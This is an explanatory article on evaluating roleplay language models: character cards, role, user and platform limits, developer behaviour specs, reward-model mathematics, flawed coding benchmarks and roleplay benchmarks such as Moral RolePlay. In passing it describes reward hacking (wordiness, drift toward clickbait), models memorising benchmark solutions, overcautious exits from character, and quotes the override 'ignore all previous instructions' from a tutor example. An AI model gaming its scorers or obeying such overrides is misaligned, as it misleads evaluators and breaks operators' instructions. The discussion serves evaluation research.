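# Evaluating roleplay and persona models: subjective quality, users who push, and breached character limits

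## Roleplay models, their characters and their limits

A roleplay model is a language model that a developer or user has trained or instructed to speak as a particular character. The character may come from a novel or from history, or the user may have invented it. Researchers also call these systems role-playing agents or persona models. They judge them by a different standard from ordinary assistants, because a reply can be true, fluent and polite but still bad if the character would never have given it. Evaluation covers the quality of the replies, how well the model stays in character when a user provokes it, and whether it keeps within the limits that the character's author, the user and the platform have set.

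Roleplay systems predate today's chatbots. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) traces them from rule-based templates through a 2021 system by Si and colleagues, which learned from *Dungeons & Dragons* dialogue to predict which character would speak next and to continue the story. After ChatGPT appeared, a user could create a character with one sentence, such as an instruction to answer as a British nobleman. Such prompts easily produced the right manner of speech, but Wang and colleagues describe characters whose personalities become inconsistent when the conversation runs long or the scene changes.

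People use roleplay models as companions, partners in interactive fiction, game characters who can talk about anything, and tutors. Character.AI, one of the most popular services, had more than 25 million monthly users and over 18 million characters, according to a May 2025 Business of Apps report that Wang and colleagues cite. Success means different things in these settings. A studio making a murder mystery game wants a character to keep the murderer's name secret until the third act. Conversations in a companion app have no planned ending, and a user may return to the same character every evening for a year.

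### The character card

The model usually gets its character from a character card, a written description of the character's history, personality, manner of speech and limits. The card typically goes into the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation and that the user may never see. Here is a short invented one:

> Name: Osric Pell, collector of harbour dues at Saltby.
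>
> History: Nineteen years in the post. Believes the player's late father cheated him of forty crowns, and means to get them back from the player.
>
> Personality: Patient, petty, courteous. Enjoys other people's fear.
>
> Speech: Short sentences. Calls everyone "my dear". Never shouts or swears.
>
> Limits: Knows nothing of the world after 1790. Threatens the player's character but never strikes them. Does not forgive the debt until the player finds the second ledger.

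This card doesn't cover most of what Pell will need to say, such as how he responds to a joke or to the player offering to marry his nephew. The model fills these gaps from its training, and two good novelists would fill them differently.

Besides writing a card, developers can train a model to play a character. Wang and colleagues write that developers can do this with open models if enough text for the role exists, while closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude take on a role well from a prompt alone but give outsiders little control. For long stories, some systems store the character's past outside the prompt. One of these, CharMap, saves memories as separate passages and adds only those relevant to the current scene to the prompt.

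### What evaluators score

Fidelity is how closely a reply matches what the described character would say, know and do, which changes as the character develops. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, or standard set of test items, that accounts for these changes. It divides the development of 87 characters from 19 novels into phases and asks a model to respond to scenarios as the character would in each phase. In one scenario, a former bully contacts Harry Potter after ten years and asks for help. Harry refuses in the early phase, hesitates in a later one and accepts in the last, so a model that plays him the same way throughout must get some of these wrong.

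Song and colleagues tested six models, and every one scored best when its prompt included an outline of how the character had changed up to that chapter. Scores were 2.2 to 8.4 points higher than with the next best kind of background information. Some of this lead may come from similarities between the outline and the answer key, since the same automatic procedure helped produce both. However, the outline in the prompt was a shortened version, and human annotators had checked the character developments used for testing.

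Coherence over many turns is separate from faithfulness to the character description. In a coherent roleplay, reply eighty fits with reply three, so the dead stay dead and Pell remembers that the player has already paid him ten crowns. A model could consistently play a cheerful, forgiving Pell for a hundred turns and be coherent but entirely unfaithful. A model can also start out faithful and then lose the character. Song and colleagues describe a widely reported failure in which the character fades into generic replies even though the description is still in the model's context.

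Evaluators may also ask whether a reply moves the plot forward by giving the user something new to react to. Another criterion is the user's enjoyment, which is why most people use roleplay models. Researchers often use the term "immersion" for the sense of dealing with a living character. Only the user can report immersion first-hand, so anyone else has to infer it.

These qualities can conflict. Suppose the player comes to Pell with half the money and a tearful apology. In one reply, he counts the coins twice, thanks the player, calling them "my dear", and names the day the rest is due. In another, he breaks down, confesses that the player's father was his only friend, and pushes the second ledger across the desk. The card supports the first reply, but plenty of players would prefer the second, which also moves the story much further. Anyone who gives each reply a single score for "quality"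 is implicitly deciding how much fidelity matters relative to enjoyment. Two evaluators who weigh them differently can rank the replies in opposite orders without either being mistaken.

### Three kinds of limit

A role limit comes from the card or system prompt and restricts what the character knows, says or does. Pell's ignorance of railways and his refusal to strike anyone are both role limits. A user limit comes from the person in the conversation, who may ask the model to leave out spiders or dead parents, or to stop altogether. A platform limit comes from the developer or operator and holds for every character on the service, whatever the card's author wrote.

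A reply that breaches any of these limits is a boundary violation, but some breaches are much more serious than others. Pell spoils a scene if he mentions a steam train, but if he carries on after the player has asked him to stop, he ignores a real person's wishes. The limits can also conflict. For example, the card's author may have written that Pell never steps out of the story, and the player may then ask him to do so.

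Such conflicts matter most when the user gives a safety signal, a sign from inside or outside the story that the scene should ease off or stop. The model can then fail by staying in the role when it should have stopped, or by leaving the role when it didn't need to.

A player has asked for a menacing villain, and the model is playing Pell, who arrives on the doorstep with eviction papers. The player then writes in brackets, to show they are speaking as themselves, that the scene is getting to them because their mother lost her flat last month. If Pell answers that tears can go on the account with the rest, the line suits the character very well, but the model has failed the player badly. A better reply would drop Pell's voice for a sentence or two, acknowledge what the player said, and ask whether they want to change the scene, take a break or carry on.

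If the player instead uses no brackets, and their character sobs on the doorstep and begs Pell to stop, the scene is working as the player intended. If the model then stops playing Pell, announces that it is an AI and lists crisis lines, it ends a story the player was enjoying because a fictional character was distressed.

Real messages often fall between these two. Players forget the brackets, and "please, I can't do this any more" could come from either the player or the character. A test that counts only the first error will give a perfect score to a model that leaves the role at every mention of tears, and a test that counts only the second will give one to a model that never leaves the role, though nobody should want either model. Fidelity scores have a similar problem. A reply that speaks from outside the story is out of character by definition, so a scorer who looks only at fidelity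 will mark down the right answer to the message in brackets.

### What developers have written down

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave. The October 2025 edition gives every instruction a level of authority. The highest is the root level, which nobody can override. Below it are the system level, which only OpenAI controls, then developers' instructions, users' instructions, and finally guidelines, which context can override without an explicit instruction. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. The default against abuse is at the user level, so lifting it takes an explicit request. In OpenAI's example, a short, balding professor asks for a roast and gets one. A player may also have Pell sneer at them if they ask, but the root-level ban on hateful content about protected groups still applies.

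The same ranking keeps a model in its role when a user tries to talk it into dropping that role. In another example, the developer has the model play a maths tutor who gives hints and never solutions. The student orders it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, and the reply that OpenAI marks as correct offers another hint. A user also cannot override a higher-level rule by persuading the model to adopt a new persona. The ban on sexual content involving minors is a fixed platform limit, set at root level, and it applies to fiction too. The restrictions on erotica and extreme gore are adjustable platform limits, set at system level, with exceptions for artistic and some other contexts. OpenAI can vary rules at that level by product or by the user's age.

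Several rules bear on when the model should break character. At root level, it must not encourage or enable self-harm, and it must respond to indirect signs of risk as well as open statements. Under a separate section on mental health, the model should acknowledge the user's feelings and never change the subject or quit the conversation. If it stops speaking as Pell, it should therefore keep talking with the player.

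In the doorstep scene, the ranking settles the extreme cases but not the ones in between. If the player hints at suicide, a root rule applies, and no card can outrank it. If the player is only upset, the mental-health section applies, which is a user-level default that a developer may explicitly override. On rank alone, "never leave character" in a card might count as an override. But OpenAI also has a root-level instruction to weigh the intent behind an order along with its wording, and the card's author was probably thinking of players who try to make Pell admit that he is a chatbot, not of a player in tears. The user's own earlier wishes are easier to deal with, because a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level. Someone who asked for a merciless villain an hour ago can withdraw the request.

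For companions, the October edition added a root-level section on real-world ties, which bars the model from engaging in a relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for relationships with other people. When a user confesses romantic feelings, OpenAI approves a warm reply that claims no special bond and rejects one that tells the user nobody else sees them so clearly. A character card for a jealous lover would call for a reply much like the rejected one.

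OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two later revisions. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse immersive roleplay that involves self-harm, sexualised content or violence. OpenAI's post on the teen protections also includes romantic roleplay among the areas that need extra care. The August 2026 revision clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers. Platform limits can thus depend on the user's age. Two careful readers of the rule on violence could disagree about whether Pell, who threatens but never strikes, is too violent for a fifteen-year-old.

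Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, dated January 2026, is the corresponding document for the Claude models, and the company treats it as the final authority on Claude's character. One of its rules concerns leaving a role. As the blogger thezvi quotes it in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude must never deceive people into thinking they are talking with a human, and must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing an AI persona under another name.

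The rule applies only when the player asks sincerely. Pell can laugh if a sailor in the story accuses Pell of being an automaton, but if the player wants to know, the model has to tell the truth, though the rule allows the story to resume a line later. As with the tears, the difficulty is working out whether the player or the player's character is speaking.

Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents describe. An evaluator can therefore use the documents as a standard to test against, but not as evidence that a model meets it. The documents also cover only the companies' own models, so an operator who runs an open model has to write its own platform limits.

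### Judges, simulators and rewards

Reading thousands of conversations by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' replies. The judge usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria with a description of each score. In *ARCANE*, the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored replies from 1 to 100 by how well the character's action and reasoning matched a reference answer for that phase of the story.

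A user simulator is a language model that plays the user. Researchers can use one to generate whole conversations in which the player begs Pell, flirts with him or tries to trick him, without recruiting anyone. These conversations are more useful the more closely the simulated player resembles real ones.

A reward model is trained on pairs of replies that people have compared, and it learns to give the preferred reply the higher score. It can then score replies that no person has read.

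Reinforcement learning trains a model using such scores. The roleplay model writes replies, each reply is scored, and training makes the kinds of reply that scored well more likely. In mathematics or programming, the score can come from a check, such as comparing the answer with a known one or running the code against tests. No such check can show whether a reply in which Pell counts the coins twice is better than one in which Pell breaks down.

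## Why roleplay lacks a clear reward signal

SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, scores models with unit tests, short programs that compare what the new code does with what it should do. Each task comes from a real bug report in an open-source Python project, and the model receives the report and the code from before the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests run on the model's change. One set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other passes both before and after a correct fix, so it catches changes that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, and coding style doesn't affect the score.

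Suppose a user asks, "Do you like me?" of a character who hides affection behind hostility, a type that Japanese fans call *tsundere*. *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, by MiniMax, the company behind the Talkie roleplay app, gives two replies that would both suit her, a flustered denial and a cold remark that the user is annoying. She could also change the subject. MiniMax writes that a hundred users might hold a hundred different and equally valid expectations. One user may have waited three weeks for her to soften, while another enjoys the insults. A plain "yes, I really like you" would be out of character, and MiniMax argues that people agree on errors like this more easily than on what makes a reply good. But ruling out that reply does not establish which of the others is best.

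Choosing a preferred reply is also hard when the characters are well known. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three models' differing continuations of a conversation between Sasuke Uchiha and Orochimaru, from the manga *Naruto*.

### How preferences become a number

Without a test for the best reply, developers fall back on a reward model. The usual formula for fitting one to people's comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each reply a reward r and predicts people's choices from the difference between two rewards:

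> P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted split is even. If A's reward is higher by 1, the prediction is that 73% of people will choose A, and if it is higher by 3, the prediction is 95%.

Suppose reply A is a hostile denial, reply B is a denial with a slip of warmth, and 60% of users prefer A. The reward model fits these preferences best when it scores A above B by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, because the formula then gives exactly 0.6.

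However, different groups of users can produce that gap. Six users in ten might always want A and the other four always want B, or every user might lean slightly towards A and choose it six times in ten. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy readings of one shared opinion. They also describe a result that when choices split evenly and each person makes only one comparison, nobody can tell a population that doesn't care from one divided into two camps with strong opposite preferences.

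A developer would want to know whether users are indifferent between two replies or split into groups that prefer different ones. Either reply will do if users are indifferent, but if they are split, the model should find out which group it is talking to. Under mild assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell these cases apart, so developers could solve this part of the problem by collecting better data.

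### What training does with a 60/40 split

If training did nothing but maximise the reward, even a tiny majority would take everything. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of a 51/49 split, after which the model would only ever produce the majority's choice. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a strength β. The best solution to this combined objective has a known form:

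> final probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × e^(r/β)

If A and B start out equally likely, the final odds of A against B are e^(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model keeps the 60/40 split. With β = 0.1 they are about 58 to 1, so the model gives A about 98% of the time, and the 40% who prefer B rarely get it.

The lower value is the realistic one. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that with an 80/20 split and β = 0.1, the model would give the majority's reply 99.9999% of the time. These figures assume that training reaches the optimum. Developers often stop earlier, which weakens the effect, but Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early can't remove it because training still moves toward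 the same optimum.

Even β = 1 preserves the 60/40 split only if the starting model is equally likely to write either reply. Suppose it was trained to be polite and writes the warmer reply, B, nine times in ten. With β = 1, the final model gives A only 14% of the time, although 60% of users prefer it. With β = 0.1, it gives A about 86% of the time. Raising β to limit the majority's influence therefore also preserves more of the starting model's bias.

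Why people disagree determines whether this concentration does harm. If only six of ten tired graders mark a correct proof as correct, a model should still produce that proof nearly every time. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about their training data, in which raters disagreed 37% of the time and much of the disagreement was probably random error. Overweighting the majority can correct such errors, but the users who wanted the hostile character to show a moment of warmth were not making an error.

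Keeping the 60/40 split would satisfy fewer users, though. If each user has a fixed preference and the model has no information about it, always giving A satisfies 60% of users, while a random 60/40 mix satisfies only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Concentrating on A reduces variety, and the same users lose out every time. A user who wants B and keeps asking for a new reply would need 2.5 attempts on average with β = 1, and about 59 with β = 0.1. To do better than 60%, the model needs information about what the particular user wants, which a single reward shared by all users doesn't contain.

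With more than two replies, the winner may be one that few people love. Halpern and colleagues show that, given unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, Bradley–Terry rewards rank replies by their Borda score, which here is a reply's average chance of beating the other candidates. The score, named after an 18th-century voting rule, favours replies that nearly everyone finds acceptable. Critics have long objected that this helps bland options beat distinctive ones.

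For example, suppose there is a third reply, in which the character shrugs and asks why the user wants to know. Suppose also that 45% of users rank the hostile denial first, the shrug second and the slip of warmth last. Another 45% have the opposite order, and the remaining 10% put the shrug first and split evenly on the other two. Users then prefer the shrug to each of the other replies by 55% to 45%, so its reward is 0.2 higher than theirs. After training with β = 0.1 from equal starting probabilities, the model shrugs 79% of the time, although only 10% of users like that reply best.

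### The cost of an imperfect scorer

The calculations so far assume a scorer that knows exactly what people prefer. Real scorers make mistakes, and a short derivation gives the cost. Suppose a scorer has to choose between two replies, one of which is worth Δ more to the user. A random choice gives, on average, a value halfway between the two. A perfect scorer always picks the better reply, which is Δ/2 above that halfway point. A scorer that is right with probability p gains Δ/2 when it is right and loses Δ/2 when it is wrong:

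> average gain = p × Δ/2 − (1 − p) × Δ/2 = (2p − 1) × Δ/2

The scorer therefore gets a fraction 2p − 1 of the perfect scorer's gain. At p = 0.7, that is 40%. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) measured about this accuracy for the best general-purpose scorers on roleplay. At p = 0.5 the scorer adds nothing, and below that it does harm.

This holds across many pairs only if accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Suppose half the pairs have a gap of 1 and half have a gap of 4. A scorer that is right on 50% of the small gaps and 90% of the large ones has an average accuracy of 70% and captures 64% of the possible gain. If those accuracies are swapped, the average is still 70%, but the scorer captures only 16% of the gain. The second pattern could arise in roleplay if a scorer reliably caught clumsy phrasing but couldn't tell a gripping scene from a dull one.

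The formula also measures how much is lost when users disagree. A scorer that always picks the denial most users prefer is right for 60% of individual users. If all users care equally about the choice, it captures 20% of the gain available from a scorer that picks each user's preferred denial.

LLM judges can also score inconsistently. *CPO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a judge may give the same reply 0.8 on one occasion and 0.7 or 0.9 on another. One common training method scores a group of replies to the same message, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. If three equally good replies happen to score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, their adjusted scores are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Replies that scored 0, 0.5 and 1 would get the same adjusted scores. Random variation in the judge's scores can therefore affect training as strongly as a large difference in quality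 would.

### Difficulties that remain with a single user

Disagreement between people is one of four difficulties. The other three would remain even if the model had only one user with settled tastes.

One reason is that qualities such as fidelity and enjoyment can conflict, and a single reward has to combine them. Suppose the reply in which Pell counts the coins scores 9 for fidelity and 5 for enjoyment, and the one in which he breaks down scores 4 and 8. The first reply gets the higher reward if fidelity carries more than 37.5% of the weight, and the second does if it carries less. The same player may weight the two qualities differently on a tense evening and a silly one.

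Sometimes no set of rewards fits a player's preferences. A player might compare replies on fidelity, plot and humour, and prefer whichever is better on two of the three. If three replies rank, from best to worst, A, B, C for fidelity, C, A, B for plot and B, C, A for humour, this player prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Rewards can't match all three preferences, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives all three replies the same reward and predicts that the player will choose each reply in a pair half the time. Halpern and colleagues describe the same pattern in groups, where majority preferences can form a cycle even though each member's preferences are consistent.

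Fang and colleagues handled these trade-offs by training separate reward models for a character's consistency and its attractiveness. This shows how a reply does on each quality but leaves open how to combine the scores. Ding and colleagues tested scorers on seven capabilities, including storytelling, role consistency, safety and engagement, and no existing scorer led on all seven. They kept a pair of replies only if the preferred one was better in at least one respect and no worse in the others. That rule makes the answer key more reliable, but it excludes choices like Pell's, where improving one quality worsens another.

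Roleplay is also hard to score because a line may have its main effect much later. Suppose Pell mentions in his fifth reply that the second ledger is in the church. The reply is lively and in character, and any judge who reads only that reply will like it. Forty replies later, the search for the ledger should begin, but the user already knows where it is, which spoils the scene. Ye and colleagues note that reward models usually score one utterance at a time and so miss such connections. Small faults can also build up. MiniMax reports that repetition and formatting errors spread through long sessions because the model picks up patterns from the earlier text.

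Coding agents also take many steps before they are scored, but the tests at the end give a definite result. A whole roleplay conversation can also be scored at the end, but that score is very weak evidence about any one line. Suppose Pell's slip lowers the final rating by one point, and each of the other 79 replies randomly raises or lowers it by about one point. An experimenter would need roughly 630 conversations with the slip and 630 without it before the difference in average ratings was twice its standard error. In a companion app with no planned ending, the choice of when to ask for a rating is also arbitrary.

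A model may also find ways to raise its score without playing the role any better, which researchers call reward hacking. Writing longer replies is a familiar example. Ye and colleagues added a penalty for replies that approach a set maximum length, because their training could otherwise reward wordiness. Scores based on users' behaviour can also be misleading. MiniMax found that models trained directly on raw signals such as session length and likes drifted towards controversial or clickbait-like content, or towards the average. Session length is ambiguous because a player may stay for another twenty turns either because Pell is frightening or because he keeps dodging a simple question.

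Reward hacking also limits the use of the 2p − 1 formula. If a scorer is 70% accurate, that figure describes the replies it was tested on. Training then moves the model towards replies the scorer rates highly, including ones it overrates, so the scorer may be less accurate on the new replies.

### Coding tests contain errors too

This contrast overstates how clear the reward signal is in coding. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of those 500, which its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the problem description. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole set because the audit covered only hard problems, but the faulty problems it found make up about 16% of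 the 500.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected working code. One task asks for a fix to a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix fails if its author chose another name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. The tests for one mathematics library check three repairs, although the description explains only one.

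Models can also raise their coding scores without becoming better programmers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions, which is evidence that their training data included this material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included memorized information about when the software had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description did not explicitly mention.

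OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents and a researcher looked more closely and judged 200 of them broken, while a separate review, with five engineers on each task, found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, while others were too lenient and passed incomplete fixes. The engineers named lenient tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by the AI agents and researcher.

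Coding scores are therefore noisy as well. Finding the faults took OpenAI several rounds of expert review, and the reviewers didn't always agree. But they could check the tests against the task descriptions. Anyone can read the description of the diagram task, see that it doesn't name `get_annotation`, and conclude that the test is wrong, whatever they think of the code. The repair is just as clear, since the benchmark's maintainers can add the name to the description or rewrite the test.

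Roleplay has no such description for the choice between a flustered denial and a cold remark. More ratings would measure the 60/40 split more precisely, but they wouldn't show that either group was mistaken. A developer could write the preferred answer into the character card, but that would remove the freedom that users wanted. The card can still specify some things. If a scorer rewards Pell for swearing, for mentioning a steam train or for forgiving the debt before the player finds the second ledger, the developer can point to the line in the card that Pell broke and correct the score.

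## Benchmarks with fixed prompts and dialogue histories

A fixed test puts every model in the same prewritten situation. Test designers choose characters from novels or history, or hire writers to invent them. They then write a prompt that contains the character card and often a scene or some earlier dialogue. Each model writes a reply, and a person or an LLM judge scores it against a rubric. A test is a fixed-history test if the prompt includes a conversation that every model has to continue.

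CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark from 2024, covers 77 characters and 13 dimensions of quality, with dialogues taken from novels and scripts. *CharacterBench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reuses CharacterEval's test dialogues but argues that ordinary conversation reveals little about most qualities. If a user says "You must have sacrificed a lot" and the character answers that it was all worth it, a rater learns something about the character's views but nothing about its memory or knowledge.

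CharacterBench, by Zhou and colleagues, contains 22,859 replies that people have scored. It covers 3,956 characters and 11 dimensions, from memory and factual accuracy to empathy and engagement. Some of these qualities show in only some replies, so Zhou and colleagues added questions aimed at one quality at a time, some written by hand and some by language models.

### How CharacterBench scores a character's knowledge

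Boundary consistency, one of the 11 dimensions, measures whether a reply stays within what the character could know in the world the card describes. Pell's ignorance of railways is one such limit. To collect material, Zhou and colleagues hired pairs of workers to chat, one as a character and the other as a user. The worker playing the character filled in the card, including the limits of the character's knowledge, and tagged the exchanges that touched on them. The researchers then picked a fragment of the card and wrote a question to test it.

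In their example, the card places the character in 17th-century England, and the user asks whether the character is familiar with computers. The model receives the card, the earlier conversation and this question, and writes the next line. General-purpose models also receive an instruction to keep the reply within 15 words. Raters then use a three-point scale:

- **1 point:** the reply crosses the boundary, for instance by showing knowledge the character couldn't have.
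- **2 points:** the reply stays within the boundary but doesn't answer the question, or shows nothing of the boundary.
- **3 points:** the reply stays within the boundary and correctly reflects it.

A reply that begins "Of course, computers..." gets 1 point. A reply in which the character calls "computer" a curious word and offers the user some ale gets 2, and one in which he says he has never heard of such a thing gets 3. A model might also have him say that he employs two computers, because in the 17th century the word meant a person who does calculations. That reply is within the boundary, but a rater who didn't know the older meaning would probably give it 1.

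Two annotators scored each reply. If they disagreed, a third joined and the three discussed the case until they agreed. This works well for the computer question, since the card largely determines the answer. CharacterBench uses the same procedure for engagement, where a consensus score can hide that one annotator enjoyed the reply and another didn't.

Many of the 2023 and 2024 models that Zhou and colleagues used to build the benchmark did badly on these questions. Claude 3 Opus got the lowest score on 77 of its 226 replies (34%), and GPT-4 on 133 of its 209 (64%). The researchers then trained an LLM judge on the human scores and had it rate 18 models on a separate test set. Converted to a five-point scale, the average English scores for boundary consistency were 4.45 for Claude 3 Opus, 4.03 for GPT-4 and 3.75 for GPT-3.5.

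These averages don't show which mistakes a model makes. On the original scale, a model that dodges every question averages 2 points, and so does one that answers half the questions perfectly and crosses the boundary on the other half. A player might not notice the first model's evasions, but the second would keep spoiling the scene.

### Re-enacted scenes and prewritten users

CoSER, a 2025 benchmark, has models re-enact scenes from novels. An LLM rater lists the places where a character's words, actions or thoughts don't fit the character's description and rates how severe each mismatch is. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes its scenes and scoring method from CoSER. No user takes part in these scenes, so the test measures acting more than conversation.

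*RMTBench* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is organised around what users want from a conversation. Some of its simulated users are curious about the character's past. A second group asks for help that suits the character's expertise, such as philosophical advice from Socrates. A third tries to make the character admit to being an AI, or provokes it over five messages with insults and other increasingly sensitive topics. A fourth mentions preferences and expects the character to remember them. For example, a user considering Finland, Australia or Egypt for a trip in August says they dislike heat and had a bad time in Melbourne, then asks where to go, and the character should suggest Finland.

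RMTBench has 80 characters, some with detailed histories and others with only a trait and no name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the users' lines, and human inspectors removed or replaced poor ones, leaving 8,156. Every model gets the same user lines but writes its own replies between them, so the test is only partly fixed. None of the ten models scored above 49.4 out of 100 for using preferences, although several scored above 90 for expressing emotion.

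The benchmark's character maintenance measure counts any reply that reveals an AI identity as a failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70.5 on it in English and Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 93.3. Many users want the character to laugh off a question such as "Which company developed you?", but the rubric makes no exception for sincere questions, which Claude must answer honestly under Anthropic's constitution. A low score could therefore mean that a model breaks character needlessly or that it answers honestly when it should.

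The benchmarks differ in how much they fix and in what the scorer reads:

| Benchmark | Characters | What every model receives | What the scorer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterEval | 77, from novels and scripts | Dialogue from the source | Replies, on 13 dimensions |
| CharacterBench | 3,956, fictional and real | Card, earlier dialogue and a user's message | The next reply |
| CoSER | From novels | Card and scene | The re-enacted scene |
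| RMTBench | 80, including custom characters | Card and the user's lines | Each reply in a long conversation |
| Moral RolePlay | 800 in the test set, from CoSER | Card and scene | Faults in each portrayal |
| ARCANE | 25 in the main test, from five novels | Scenario, question and a point in the story | One reply for each phase of the character's development |

### How well models play villains

Moral RolePlay, the benchmark by Yi and colleagues, tests whether models play bad people as well as good ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the characters into four moral levels:

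- **Level 1, moral paragons:** virtuous and altruistic characters, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*.
- **Level 2, flawed but good:** well-meaning characters with personal failings or questionable methods.
- **Level 3, egoists:** self-serving characters who may manipulate others but don't necessarily wish them harm.
- **Level 4, villains:** characters who actively try to hurt others or cause chaos, such as the cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon.

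Only 2.6% of the 54,591 portrayals in the full dataset are villains, so Yi and colleagues built a balanced test set with 200 characters from each level. They told each model that it was an expert actor and gave it a character description and a scene. LLM raters then looked for behaviour that contradicted the character's listed traits and gave each fault between 1 and 5 points. The score for a character is:

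> S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × D_m + 0.15 × T

Here D is the sum of all fault points, D_m is the largest single fault, and T is the number of turns in which the character speaks. The last term compensates for length, since a longer part gives an actor more chances to make mistakes.

In one scene from the preprint by Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), the scheming queen Maeve tries to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. Claude Opus 4.1 had her give away vital information, a 5-point deduction, and snarl with open rage, a 3-point deduction. The score starts at 5, drops by half the total deductions and a tenth of the largest one, and rises by 0.15 for each turn. If Maeve spoke six times, she would score 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. GLM-4.6 played the same scene as a battle of wits, and its Maeve received a single 4-point deduction, for a reckless provocation. With six turns, she would score 3.5.

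Across 18 models, the average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline (0.43 of 0.59) comes between flawed but good characters and egoists. Each extra fault point lowers the score by 0.5, so the whole decline amounts to roughly one more minor fault per character. The pattern was much the same whether the prompt told the model to be the character or to play the character. Individual models sometimes depart from it. Qwen3 Max, for example, scored higher on villains than on egoists.

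The preprint also reports an average penalty of 3.41 for negative traits, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains' negative traits, hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52) had the highest averages, while cruelty averaged 3.33. Yi and colleagues noticed that models often replaced scheming with open aggression, as Claude did with Maeve. A model that did this would play Pell badly, because Pell is patient and courteous and never shouts.

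### Whether safety training explains the decline

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches a model to be honest and harmless. They argue that it also suppresses deceit and selfishness in fiction. In the preprint, they listed the discovery of this "root cause" among their contributions. They dropped it from the list in the published version but still conclude that the failure is "rooted in a conflict with their core safety alignment".

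Besides the trait penalties, their main evidence is the performance of the Claude models, which they describe as strongly safety-trained. These models rank near the top of Arena, a leaderboard of general chatbot ability, but between 10th and 16th for playing villains. However, a high Arena rank doesn't show that a model can act at all. A fairer comparison sets each model's villains against its own paragons, using the scores that Yi and colleagues report:

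| Model | Paragons | Villains | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 3.35 | 2.54 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 2.48 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.25 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning | 3.20 | 2.53 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.42 | 2.75 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.32 | 2.71 | 0.61 |
| Average of all 18 | 3.21 | 2.62 | 0.59 |
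| Qwen3 Max | 2.83 | 2.33 | 0.50 |

All four Claude entries drop by more than the average, as the explanation predicts, but Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro drop by similar amounts. Yi and colleagues have no separate measure of how much safety training each model received, so they can't show that more training goes with a larger drop. Qwen3 Max has the lowest villain score, but it's also poor at playing paragons.

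The penalties for loyalty are harder to explain. In the preprint, loyal paragons have an average penalty of 3.43, about the same as manipulative egoists (3.42) and slightly more than manipulative villains (3.39). It isn't obvious why safety training would make a model play a loyal hero badly. The penalty for a trait also depends on the type of character that has it. Resilient paragons average 2.93 and resilient egoists 3.22, though resilience doesn't conflict with any safety rule. High penalties for a trait may therefore partly reflect the rest of the character.

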